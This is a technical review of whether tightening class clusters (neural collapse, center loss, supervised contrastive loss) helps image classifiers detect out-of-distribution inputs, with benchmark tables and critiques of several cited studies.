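Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger neural collapse, which tightens class clusters, improves novelty detection, whereas Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, concludes that a loss designed to tighten clusters worsens it. The two studies used different scores, layers and out-of-distribution images, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

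Much of the evidence fits the idea that tightening helps detection when it shrinks the distances of new ID images from their class more than it shrinks those of OOD images, and harms detection when the OOD distances shrink more. Bahri and colleagues assumed that the ID distances shrink more when they explained why label smoothing improved nearest-neighbour scores, but other experiments suggest that this doesn't always hold.

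### Collapse across the layers of one network

Harun and colleagues measured collapse with a quantity called NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) trace(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. With many classes, NC1 is close to the average ratio of within-class to between-class variance along the directions that separate the classes. It is 0 at full collapse and about 1 when images scatter around their class mean as widely as the class means scatter around each other.

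One experiment measured NC1, detection error and transfer error at various layers of a VGG17, a 17-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet-100. NC1 is lower when a layer's class clusters are tighter. Detection error is FPR95 with the energy score, and transfer error is the error rate of a small classifier trained on the layer's features to recognise the classes of a different dataset. Across layers, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error, so layers with tighter clusters tended to detect OOD inputs better but give worse features for new tasks.

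Later layers in this comparison are more collapsed, but they also respond to more abstract content and follow more of the network's computation. The energy score needs logits, so an inner layer needs its own classifier, which is usually weaker. The correlation therefore can't show whether a layer detects better because its clusters are tighter or because it comes later.

### A loose encoder and a frozen projector

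Harun and colleagues built a network that uses different layers for transfer and detection. The encoder keeps its class clusters loose so that its features transfer well. The projector after it produces more collapsed features, and the detector uses the logits computed from them.

An entropy regularizer keeps the encoder loose. For a batch of N images with normalized features z_n, it adds 0.05 times this term to the loss:

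L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z_n − z_i‖.

The term depends only on the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the batch. It is 0.69 when that distance is 0.5 and 3.0 when it is 0.05, and it pushes the image away from its neighbour ten times as strongly in the second case. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes holds about five images per class, so the nearest neighbour is often from the same class, and the term then spreads out the images within that class.

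The projector has two layers whose weights form a simplex ETF and stay frozen during training. The simplex has one direction per output unit, not one per class, so it doesn't place the 100 class centres directly. The projector is followed by L2 normalization and then a learned classifier. The table gives both errors as percentages, averaged over eight OOD datasets.

| Network | Layer | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
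|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| ResNet-18 | projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| Small vision transformer | encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| Small vision transformer | projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |

A standard VGG17 without these mechanisms had a detection error of 94.92% and a transfer error of 49.54%, so the new design improved both. But a detector that accepts 95% of inputs at random would also have a detection error of 95%. The standard ResNet-18 did worse, at 97.40%.

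Label smoothing may explain part of this weakness. Harun and colleagues used a smoothing strength of 0.1 in every network because earlier work had found that smoothing strengthens collapse. Müller and Hein also found that Energy did badly on large models trained with smoothing. Part of the 30-point gain over the standard VGG17 may therefore come from repairing damage caused by smoothing.

The OOD datasets are also imperfect. One contains photographs of cat and dog breeds, including Chihuahuas and boxers, which are also ImageNet-100 classes. A detector should accept images of these shared breeds, but doing so counts as an error here. The VGG17 accepted 99% of the aircraft photographs using features from either layer, perhaps because ImageNet-100 has a class for aircraft wings.

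### The same layer in ten networks

Harun and colleagues also changed one part of their VGG17 design at a time. Comparing these variants at the same position in the network removes most of the confounding from depth. The table lists them from the most collapsed projector to the least.

| Change to the full method | NC1 of projector | Detection error, projector | Transfer error, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
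| Class weights also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49 | 57.42 |
| No entropy regularizer | 0.260 | 67.46 | 44.56 |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73 | 43.33 |
| Batch normalization | 0.372 | 69.47 | 51.96 |
| One projector layer instead of two | 0.375 | 87.37 | 45.37 |
| None | 0.393 | 65.10 | 41.85 |
| Entropy regularizer twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87 | 42.62 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84 | 59.56 |
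| Learned projector | 0.498 | 74.00 | 39.38 |
| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.93 | not reported |

Across these ten networks, NC1 barely correlates with detection error (about 0.07, or 0.2 without the one-layer projector). The frozen projector and L2 normalization both strengthened collapse and lowered detection error, by 8.9 and 3.8 points respectively. Freezing the class weights strengthened collapse far more but raised detection error by 4.4 points. Removing the entropy regularizer also tightened the projector's clusters and raised detection error slightly. The one-layer projector had almost the same NC1 as the full method, but its detection error was 22 points higher.

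Collapse strongly predicts which layer of a network detects novelty best but hardly predicts which of several networks does. Each variant changes more than collapse. Harun and colleagues also report no spread over training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise. In another exception to the rule, the vision transformer's projector was slightly less collapsed than the last layer of a standard transformer (2.748 against 2.467), but its detection error was seven points lower.

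### Center loss on CIFAR-10

Center loss, the older face-recognition method that Miller and colleagues had tested, adds this term to cross-entropy:

L_center = (1/N) Σ_i ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖²,

where z_i is here the feature before normalization and c_{y_i} is a learned centre for its class. The pull towards the centre is proportional to the distance, so it weakens as the feature approaches but reaches zero only at the centre itself. The term doesn't push centres apart, and cross-entropy has to keep the classes separate.

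Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with this term at a weight of 0.01 and without it. The network combined features from an early stage and the last stage. After training, Ray normalized the features and computed a Mahalanobis distance. A small network called a calibration head then combined that distance with the largest cosine to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

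| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With center loss, one run | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 | 93.40 |
| Without center loss, same seed | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 | 93.11 |
| With center loss, mean of five runs | 92.33 ± 1.34 | 89.30 ± 0.39 | 98.48 ± 2.13 | 93.37 ± 0.85 | 93.44 ± 0.13 |

Adding center loss lowered the average by 1.17 points, but Ray ran the version without it only once. If that version's results vary as much as those with center loss, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, as large as the effect. One of the five runs with center loss reached 94.48%, close to the single run without it. The evidence from CIFAR-100 is stronger, because the run without center loss is 1.5 points above the mean of the five runs with it, which have a standard deviation of only 0.39.

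The calibration head complicates the comparison because Ray trained it on noise images and 5,000 images from the SVHN test set. Ray tested on the other SVHN images, so no image appears in both sets, but only CIFAR-100, one of the three test sources, was new to the head. Training the head on noise alone, still with center loss, gave an AUROC of 92.22% on SVHN, slightly higher than with SVHN images. The SVHN images therefore probably don't explain the result, but Ray didn't compare the two losses without them.

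The CIFAR-100 test is also easier than usual because Ray kept only 50 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10, such as flowers, fruit and household items. This leaves out classes like foxes, which could be mistaken for dogs.

Miller and colleagues had found the opposite on their open-set benchmarks, where center loss beat a distance-based cross-entropy with no tightening term. They measured distances to class centres, without a covariance matrix or a calibration head. The two studies also used different networks and unknown classes, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect.

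### How a tighter cluster can lose a novel input

Tightening can remove the details that distinguish a novel class from a known one. Suppose new dog images typically differ from the dog prototype by 0.30 in build and fur and by 0.10 in an unrelated direction that training didn't tighten, for a total distance of √(0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.32. A fox differs by 0.60 in build and fur and by the same 0.10 in the other direction, so its distance is 0.61, or 1.9 times the dogs'.

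Now suppose training shrinks all differences in build and fur tenfold. The dogs are then 0.104 from their prototype and the fox 0.117, only 1.1 times as far. The dog cluster is three times tighter, but the fox is harder to detect. An image of a house number that is 1.2 from the prototype, in directions that training doesn't shrink, would stay at that distance. It would go from 3.8 times as far away as the dogs to 11.5 times, so the same tightening would make this OOD input easier to detect.

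Training can also leave too few directions in which OOD inputs could differ from ID ones. A classifier with ten classes needs only nine directions to separate them. If it suppresses all other directions for every input, even an image unlike any in the training data is mapped into the nine-dimensional space of the known classes.

Collapse can also harm the Mahalanobis score, because the score divides squared deviations by the variance of the training features. Suppose collapse reduces the training variance in one direction to 0.00001, and the score adds 0.00001 to each variance to keep the covariance matrix invertible, as Ray's does. A new dog image that deviates by only 0.03 in that direction gets a squared distance of 0.0009/0.00002 = 45. An OOD image that deviates by 0.5 in a direction with a variance of 0.01 gets only about 25. The detector therefore scores the dog as more novel than the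 OOD image. A covariance matrix with such unequal variances is called ill-conditioned.

Ray offers two explanations for the harm from center loss. The first is ill-conditioning, but Ray doesn't compare the two networks' covariance matrices. The second is that center loss narrows the gap between classes, so a feature midway between two class means gets a low Mahalanobis distance. Ray supports this with a theorem whose proof gives the midpoint a squared distance of (Δ/2)²/ε, where Δ is the distance between the means and ε is the 0.00001 above.

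That formula makes the explanation unlikely. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training features can't exceed their number of dimensions, 512. The midpoint gets a lower distance only if Δ is below 0.143, so the class means would have to be less than about 8° apart. Ray also reports that center loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5, so the gaps between classes grew relative to the size of the clusters.

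### Class collapse under supervised contrastive loss

SupCon is the best-studied case of losing detail within a class. At its optimum, all training images of a class map to the same point, which is known as class collapse. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that this collapse removes variation within classes that could be crucial when the features are used for a new task.

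Even when training images collapse, new images may not. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) constructs networks that minimise the SupCon loss without class collapse at test time, so a low loss alone doesn't force new images together. However, the minimiser with the smallest weights does collapse. The paper attributes collapse to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions.

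The paper also finds that gradient descent learns features of subclasses, such as dog breeds, early in training and then unlearns them. If the same happens with features that would separate foxes from dogs, there may be a best time to stop training. This fits the experiment in which Haas and colleagues trained on collapse measures alone, where detection improved at first and then got worse in nearly all the networks.

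Proposed remedies preserve some of the variation within classes. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* derives a formula for the variance of the features at the optimum and uses it to choose settings that balance variation within and between classes. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) cites earlier work in which adding an unsupervised loss, which opposes collapse, to the supervised loss improved transfer.

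These papers measure collapse by how well features transfer to new tasks, but detection requires less of the features. Classifying foxes and wolves requires separating them from each other, while detecting them as novel only requires separating both from dogs. In the experiments of Sehwag and colleagues, adding labels to a contrastive loss improved the detection of CIFAR-10 images by a network trained on CIFAR-100. The theory gives a plausible reason why SupCon could miss similar classes, but that result doesn't show this harm.

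### Training sets that come from a single domain

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) provides the clearest measurements of lost directions. It studies training sets whose classes all share one visual setting. In a set of tissue slides, for example, every image has the same staining and magnification. These properties don't help to tell the classes apart, so cross-entropy doesn't train the network to represent them, even though they would distinguish a tissue slide from a street scene.

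The study measures how many directions the features use with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the feature covariance's eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four holds 70% of the variance and the others 10% each, the rank is about 2.6. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, whose feature vector has 2,048 entries. The last column is for teacher-guided training, the remedy the study proposes.

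| Training set | Classes | Effective rank, cross-entropy | Share of variance within classes | Effective rank, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 15.9 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 117.1 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 47.0 |
| Waste items | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 64.9 |
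| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 389.3 |

On six of the eight datasets, the rank is close to the number of classes, roughly what a simplex would give. On the other two, rocks and waste items vary so much within each class that the network kept many more directions.

A theorem in the study explains why distance scores could then fail. If ID and OOD features look alike in the main class directions and both have little energy elsewhere, their nearest-neighbour scores must be similar. The stated bound is too tight, because the proof applies a limit on squared distances to ordinary distances. Suppose every ID feature coincides with a training feature, while each OOD feature differs from one only by 0.1 in a suppressed direction. The two sets of nearest-neighbour distances then differ by 0.1, but the theorem allows at most 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The general argument still holds with a looser bound.

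The suppressed directions still hold some information. In 28 of 30 training runs on the six low-rank sets, OOD features had more energy in these directions than ID features did. The Mahalanobis score gives extra weight to low-variance directions, and it did better than scores without this weighting on images from other domains.

### The effect depends on the score and the kind of input

*Beyond the Class Subspace* tests each network on OOD images from held-out classes in the same domain and on OOD images from a different domain. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the eight sets, following the OpenOOD convention of counting OOD images as positive. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a large and varied image collection.

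| Network | Other domain, Mahalanobis | Other domain, KNN | Held-out class, Mahalanobis | Held-out class, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 25.55 | 34.98 | 70.12 | 70.28 |
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 32.02 | 44.39 | 80.76 | 64.68 |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | 13.94 | 22.71 | 59.07 | 68.39 |
| DINOv2, no further training | 1.09 | not reported | 81.21 | not reported |
| DINOv2, trained with cross-entropy | 22.30 | 31.87 | 68.30 | 66.94 |

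Training DINOv2 on the class labels made it worse at detecting inputs from other domains, where its error rose from 1.1% to 22.3%, but better at detecting held-out classes, where its error fell from 81.2% to 68.3%. The architecture and score were the same with and without this training, so the training caused the change. The study also found that the effective rank falls during this training.

Whether SupCon detects novelty better than cross-entropy can depend on the score, even when the features are the same. For held-out classes, SupCon was 5.6 points better than cross-entropy under KNN but 10.6 points worse under Mahalanobis. An ill-conditioned covariance could produce this pattern, although the study doesn't measure it for SupCon. On images from other domains, SupCon was worse under both scores. The training also differed: SupCon was trained for 500 epochs with a temperature of 0.5, and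 cross-entropy for 300 epochs.

Logit scores had the highest errors on other domains. With the cross-entropy ResNet-50, Energy had an error of 52.7%, twice that of Mahalanobis. On held-out classes, their errors were much closer, at 73.9% and 70.1%.

Low rank doesn't predict which training set is hardest for novelty detection. The cross-entropy ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue had one of the lowest ranks, yet its Mahalanobis error was only 12.7% on other domains and 40.6% on held-out classes. The network trained on rocks had by far the highest rank but an error of 83.5% on held-out classes. The rock training set is also much smaller than the colon tissue set, with 1,245 images compared with 46,650, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rank.

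### Borrowing the lost directions from a teacher

Teacher-guided training tries to keep the directions that cross-entropy discards. It uses a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and works in four steps.

1. Compute the teacher's feature for every training image and the mean feature of each class.
2. Remove from each teacher feature the part that lies along the directions separating the class means. The residual describes style, texture and other differences unrelated to the class.
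3. Train the ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, and add a small extra network that predicts this residual from the ResNet's features. The added loss is one minus the cosine between the prediction and the residual.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The method lowered average FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points under Mahalanobis and 12.3 under KNN, and improved detection of held-out classes. Classification accuracy rose on five of the eight sets and fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses.

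A higher rank may not fully explain the gain. The teacher learned from a far wider range of images than the training set contains, so the student also gains information about the visual world that changing its own clusters could not provide. When the student was itself a DINOv2, the gains were small, and the Mahalanobis error on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%.

The best weight for the added loss also depends on the kind of OOD input. With satellite images as the ID data, the Mahalanobis error on other domains was lowest at a weight of 1 (1.8%, compared with 13.7% for cross-entropy). On held-out classes, the error was lowest at the smallest weight tested, 0.5, and rose from 37.5% there to 48.7% at a weight of 2.

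### Which layer, and how much tightening?

The evidence conflicts on which layer detects novel inputs better. Harun and colleagues found that the collapsed projector did better than the looser encoder, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the encoder did better than the projection head in a SupCon network. Harun and colleagues scored with energy, which depends on a classifier trained on the layer, while Sun and colleagues used KNN, which compares all the directions in the feature. Harun and colleagues' projector is also frozen and has 512 outputs, while Sun and colleagues' is learned and has 128. Neither paper reports both scores at both layers, so the effect of the layer can't be separated from that of the score.

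The right degree of tightening is the least certain condition. Ray tested only two settings of center loss, and Harun and colleagues' variants differ in architecture or loss as well as in the amount of collapse. Wu and colleagues' ablation suggests that the right degree depends on the other loss terms. Their clustering term made detection worse when they added it to outlier exposure alone, but better when a separation loss also acted on the outliers. The condition on relative shrinkage predicts this result, since the separation loss kept the outliers from contracting along with the known classes.

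## Do these objectives beat well-tuned cross-entropy?

On CIFAR-10, some of these objectives beat cross-entropy, mainly on far-OOD images. With more classes, the advantage mostly disappears, and on near-OOD images the objectives often do worse than cross-entropy. The comparison also depends on how well the cross-entropy network is tuned, because longer training, stronger augmentation or a different detection score can improve results as much as a new loss.

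### Forty methods on the same test images

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, training each network three times, and applied 20 post-hoc scores to it. For methods that change training, they used each method's official code and settings where possible, again with three runs on these datasets. On ImageNet-1K, they used a pretrained ResNet-50 for cross-entropy and did not repeat any runs.

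Three methods in the table haven't appeared earlier in this report. ASH is a post-hoc method that removes the small entries of a feature vector and rescales the rest before computing the logits. NPOS adds artificial outliers during training and, like CIDER, has no final linear classifier. RotPred trains the network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class, and doesn't shape clusters on a sphere. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC, in per cent.

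| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Cross-entropy, ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| CIDER | 90.7 / 94.7 | 73.1 / 80.5 | 80.6 / 90.7 | 69.0 / 92.2 |
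| NPOS | 89.8 / 94.1 | 78.4 / 82.3 | 79.4 / 94.5 | no result |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.1 / 95.5 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 77.3 / 92.3 | 70.8 / 85.5 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 / 96.7 | 78.5 / 81.5 | 82.7 / 93.0 | 74.6 / 91.5 |
| RotPred | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 81.6 / 92.6 | 76.5 / 90.0 |

CIDER, NPOS, Generalized ODIN and LogitNorm beat MSP on far-OOD images on every dataset with results. On near-OOD images, all four beat MSP on CIFAR-10 but do worse than MSP on datasets with more classes. However, MSP is the easiest baseline to beat on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with KNN on the same cross-entropy network raises far-OOD AUROC from 77.8% to 82.4%, which is higher than the AUROC of either CIDER or LogitNorm.

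CIDER uses the KNN score, so comparing it with a cross-entropy network that also uses KNN keeps the scoring method the same. The table gives CIDER's AUROC minus that of cross-entropy, in percentage points.

| OOD group | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | +0.1 | −7.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Far | +1.8 | −1.9 | −2.5 | +2.0 |

The far-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 and the near-OOD deficit on CIFAR-100 are much larger than the variation between runs, which was at most 0.4 points for these results. The ImageNet-200 differences are less certain because CIDER's standard deviation across runs there was about 1.7 points. Kasarla and colleagues tested the publicly released CIDER network on CIFAR-100 and also found it worse than cross-entropy on near-OOD images, by three points, so the deficit doesn't come only from how Zhang and colleagues retrained CIDER.

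Similarities between classes in the two datasets may explain part of the deficit. CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class, and CIFAR-10, one of its two near-OOD sets, contains other trucks. A loss that pulls pickup trucks into a tight cluster may discard the details that separate them from these other trucks.

The benchmark results may also understate how well the training methods perform. Zhang and colleagues automatically tuned the settings of each post-hoc score on validation images that included 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes. For training methods, they kept the official settings where they could, and CIDER's CIFAR-100 settings came from experiments on a ResNet-34. On ImageNet-1K, if a training method had no official checkpoint, they fine-tuned a cross-entropy network with it for only 30 epochs at a small learning rate of 0.001. They suggest that these methods may need larger models or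 longer training on large datasets.

CSI's training clearly went wrong in the benchmark. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy, so poor training probably explains its poor detection there (71.5% near, 66.3% far). The same check isn't possible for CIDER, because its official code did not include a way to measure accuracy.

The post-hoc scores also have a selection problem, because choosing the best one for each dataset after seeing the test results makes cross-entropy look better than it would be in use. ASH, for example, is the best of the 20 on ImageNet-1K for both groups, but on CIFAR-10 its near-OOD AUROC is 15 points below KNN's. The near-OOD result doesn't depend on this choice, since plain MSP beats all four normalized methods outside CIFAR-10.

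Newer methods are hard to place in this table. The benchmark's public leaderboard, described in OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), accepts new entries. Its evaluation software takes a finished network as input, so it fixes the test images and metrics but not the amount of training. For example, *RankOOD* (2026) trains with a loss that learns an ordering of the classes, and reports an AUROC at least 1.5 points higher than cross-entropy. It trains for 300 to 500 epochs, while LogitNorm trains for about 200. Each epoch on CIFAR-10 also takes longer (13.8 seconds against 8.3), so a full run takes about 2.5 to 4 times as long as LogitNorm's.

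### Four losses, five runs each

In a smaller but more tightly controlled study, Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses, for 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 90 on ImageNet-200. They chose the learning rate and each loss's settings by accuracy on validation images of known classes.

Triplet loss requires an image to be closer, by a margin, to another image of its class than to an image of a different class. Average precision (AP) loss rewards the network for ranking the images of a class above all others. The prototype loss is a distance-based cross-entropy plus a small center loss. Each table cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

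| Loss | Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | entropy of the probabilities | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | entropy (CIFAR-10), MSP (others) | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | distance to nearest training feature | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |
| AP | entropy of the probabilities | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |

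On CIFAR-10, the losses differ by at most about one point on near-OOD images and 1.4 points on far-OOD images. The gaps grow with the number of classes. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy beats the prototype loss by 2.8 points on near-OOD images, where neither loss varied by more than 0.2 points between runs. Triplet loss performs worst on ImageNet-200, and its accuracy also falls to 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find in a large and varied set of classes.

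These results say little about CIDER, which the study cites but doesn't test. The prototype loss works with squared Euclidean distances between unnormalized features f and prototypes m_c. Its probability for class c is proportional to exp(−g‖f − m_c‖²), where g is a fixed factor, and the exponent expands to

−g‖f‖² + 2g f·m_c − g‖m_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving a linear classifier with weight vectors 2g m_c and offsets −g‖m_c‖². On the unit sphere the offsets would cancel too, leaving normalized softmax with a scale of 2g. Genç and colleagues used g = 0.1, and at the resulting scale of 0.2, even a perfectly collapsed ten-class simplex gives the correct class a probability of only 0.12. The loss therefore requires long features and prototypes, whereas CIDER fixes all lengths at one.

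The score also discards much of the information the clusters could provide. Suppose a feature has a squared distance of 10 from the dog prototype and 60 from each of nine others. With g = 0.1, its probability of being a dog is 0.943. If the feature moves 10 units at right angles to the lines joining it to the prototypes, the squared distances become 110 and 160, and the probability is still 0.943. MSP and entropy therefore can't detect when OOD features move in directions the classes don't use, however tight the clusters are, whereas a distance score could.

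Comparing the study by Genç and colleagues with the larger benchmark by Zhang and colleagues helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. For cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, their results agree to within 0.3 points when both use probability-based scores. With KNN, a nearest-neighbour score, networks of the same kind reached 90.6% on near-OOD and 93.0% on far-OOD images in the benchmark, better than all four pairs tested by Genç and colleagues. Triplet loss led on near-OOD CIFAR-10 images with a nearest-neighbour score, so its lead over cross-entropy probably comes from the score.

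### How much a better-trained classifier gains

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether open-set methods improve detection more than a better classifier would. They trained a small VGG-style network on five benchmarks with MSP and with two versions of Chen and colleagues' reciprocal points method. Across the benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC correlated at 0.95.

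That figure mixes differences between datasets with the effect of accuracy within each one. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to separate from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. These differences would produce a high correlation even if accuracy had no effect within any dataset.

Their ImageNet test avoids this problem because all the networks have the same 1,000 known classes and are tested on the same unknown ones. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among five ResNets that differ in depth, it was at least 0.99 for both groups. Depth may improve accuracy and detection separately, so this result doesn't establish that one causes the other.

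Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so a classifier with a lower test loss should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should then be a better sign of novelty. The last step is weak because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. It doesn't constrain how confident a dog classifier is when given an image of a fox.

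Given this correlation, Vaze and colleagues tried to strengthen the baseline by training the same network for 600 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule, stronger augmentation and label smoothing. They then scored inputs with either MSP or the maximum logit. The table gives AUROC averaged over five splits into known and unknown classes. The last column is the average over six benchmarks, two of which are not shown.

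| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline, figures from an earlier paper | 88.6 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| MSP, improved training | 96.0 | 90.1 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Maximum logit, improved training | 97.1 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| Reciprocal points, published | 96.7 | 91.0 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| Reciprocal points, improved training | 96.8 | 93.9 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |

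The improved training raises the average by 13.9 points, and changing the score adds 1.7. With the same training recipe, the reciprocal-point method performs as well as the maximum logit.

The 57.7% on TinyImageNet in the first row is also the softmax baseline that Miller and colleagues compared with their 76.0% for class anchor clustering, a cluster-tightening loss. Vaze and colleagues reached 82.7% with a softmax classifier, so longer and better training can improve softmax by more than the 18-point gain from class anchor clustering. Miller and colleagues' ablation, in which all the losses shared one architecture, is still evidence that an anchor term helps under their own training recipe.

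Vaze and colleagues' baseline uses label smoothing, although Lee and Cheon found that every smoothing strength they tried lowered AUROC. Both results can be true because the baseline changed several things at once, so smoothing may not have contributed to its large gain. A version with the same training length and augmentation but ordinary labels might detect novelty even better. Vaze and colleagues also added smoothing to the reciprocal-point method, so the comparison between the last rows of the table is fair in that respect.

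On classes that differ only in fine details, the results depended on the dataset. Vaze and colleagues built tests from birds, cars and aircraft, with some species or models known and others unknown, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on scene photographs. For the unknown classes most similar to the known ones, the maximum logit of a cross-entropy network beat reciprocal points on birds (79.3% against 75.5%) and aircraft (82.3% against 77.7%). Reciprocal points were better on cars (83.6% against 82.2%) and on ImageNet (74.0% against 72.8%). The two methods' accuracies were within one point of each other on every dataset.

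Better augmentation also helps cross-entropy on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. With ASH as the score, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result of any method in their benchmark, and far-OOD AUROC from 95.7% to 96.1%. On the same test, CIDER reached 69.0% near-OOD and 92.2% far-OOD.

### Where accuracy stops being a guide

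Better classification accuracy doesn't always bring better detection. In the benchmark, LogitNorm was less accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (94.3% against 95.1%) but detected both groups of OOD images better than every post-hoc score. The prototype loss of Genç and colleagues had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 78.2%, but lower AUROC than cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues applied several strong post-hoc scores to a vision transformer with an ImageNet accuracy of 81.1% and a ResNet-50 with 76.2%, and found no clear advantage for the transformer. They suspect that the scores, most of which were designed for convolutional networks, don't suit transformers.

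The training recipe can also raise accuracy while harming detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise a 2026 study by Krumpl and others, who tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight OOD sets, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from the adversarially trained networks, which were the least accurate, to those trained with the original ResNet recipe. It then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization, such as MixUp and CutMix. No score was best for every recipe.

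MixUp and CutMix train on combinations of two images, with a label divided between the two classes. Like smoothed labels, these mixed labels discourage the network from giving any class a probability near one. RegMixup, a related method, shows a similar pattern in the benchmark on ImageNet-200. It raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3% and near-OOD AUROC with MSP from 83.3% to 84.1%, but lowered near-OOD AUROC with ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. On ImageNet-1K, it raised near-OOD AUROC with both scores, by 1.0 point with MSP and 0.3 with ASH.

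"Well-tuned" can mean tuned for accuracy or tuned for detection. A cross-entropy network tuned for accuracy is usually a strong detector, much stronger than the baselines in many papers. But the training recipe that gives the highest accuracy isn't necessarily the best for detection, and which detection score works best also depends on the recipe.

### Which score suits which network

Tightening clusters changes which scores work well, so comparing losses under a single score can favour one of them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested how regular this dependence is. They trained VGG-13 networks and vision transformers on four datasets, using three training methods that let a network express low confidence. For each network, they computed eight measures of neural collapse on the training images, covering the spread within classes, the lengths and angles of the class means and class weights,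 and how well the means align with the weights.

They then used a Mantel test to check whether networks with similar geometry also have similar rankings of scores. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70 in every kind of training. Scores based on prototypes or class boundaries did better when collapse was stronger and the class means lined up with the weights, while scores based on gradients or the overall shape of the feature cloud did better when collapse was weaker. The link remained after they controlled for accuracy, which fits the dip that Krumpl and others found.

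Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from the eight measures alone, without any OOD images. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. They then measured the gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single score used everywhere. The comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best score on it, whereas a user would have to choose from the shortlist without knowing which score is best.

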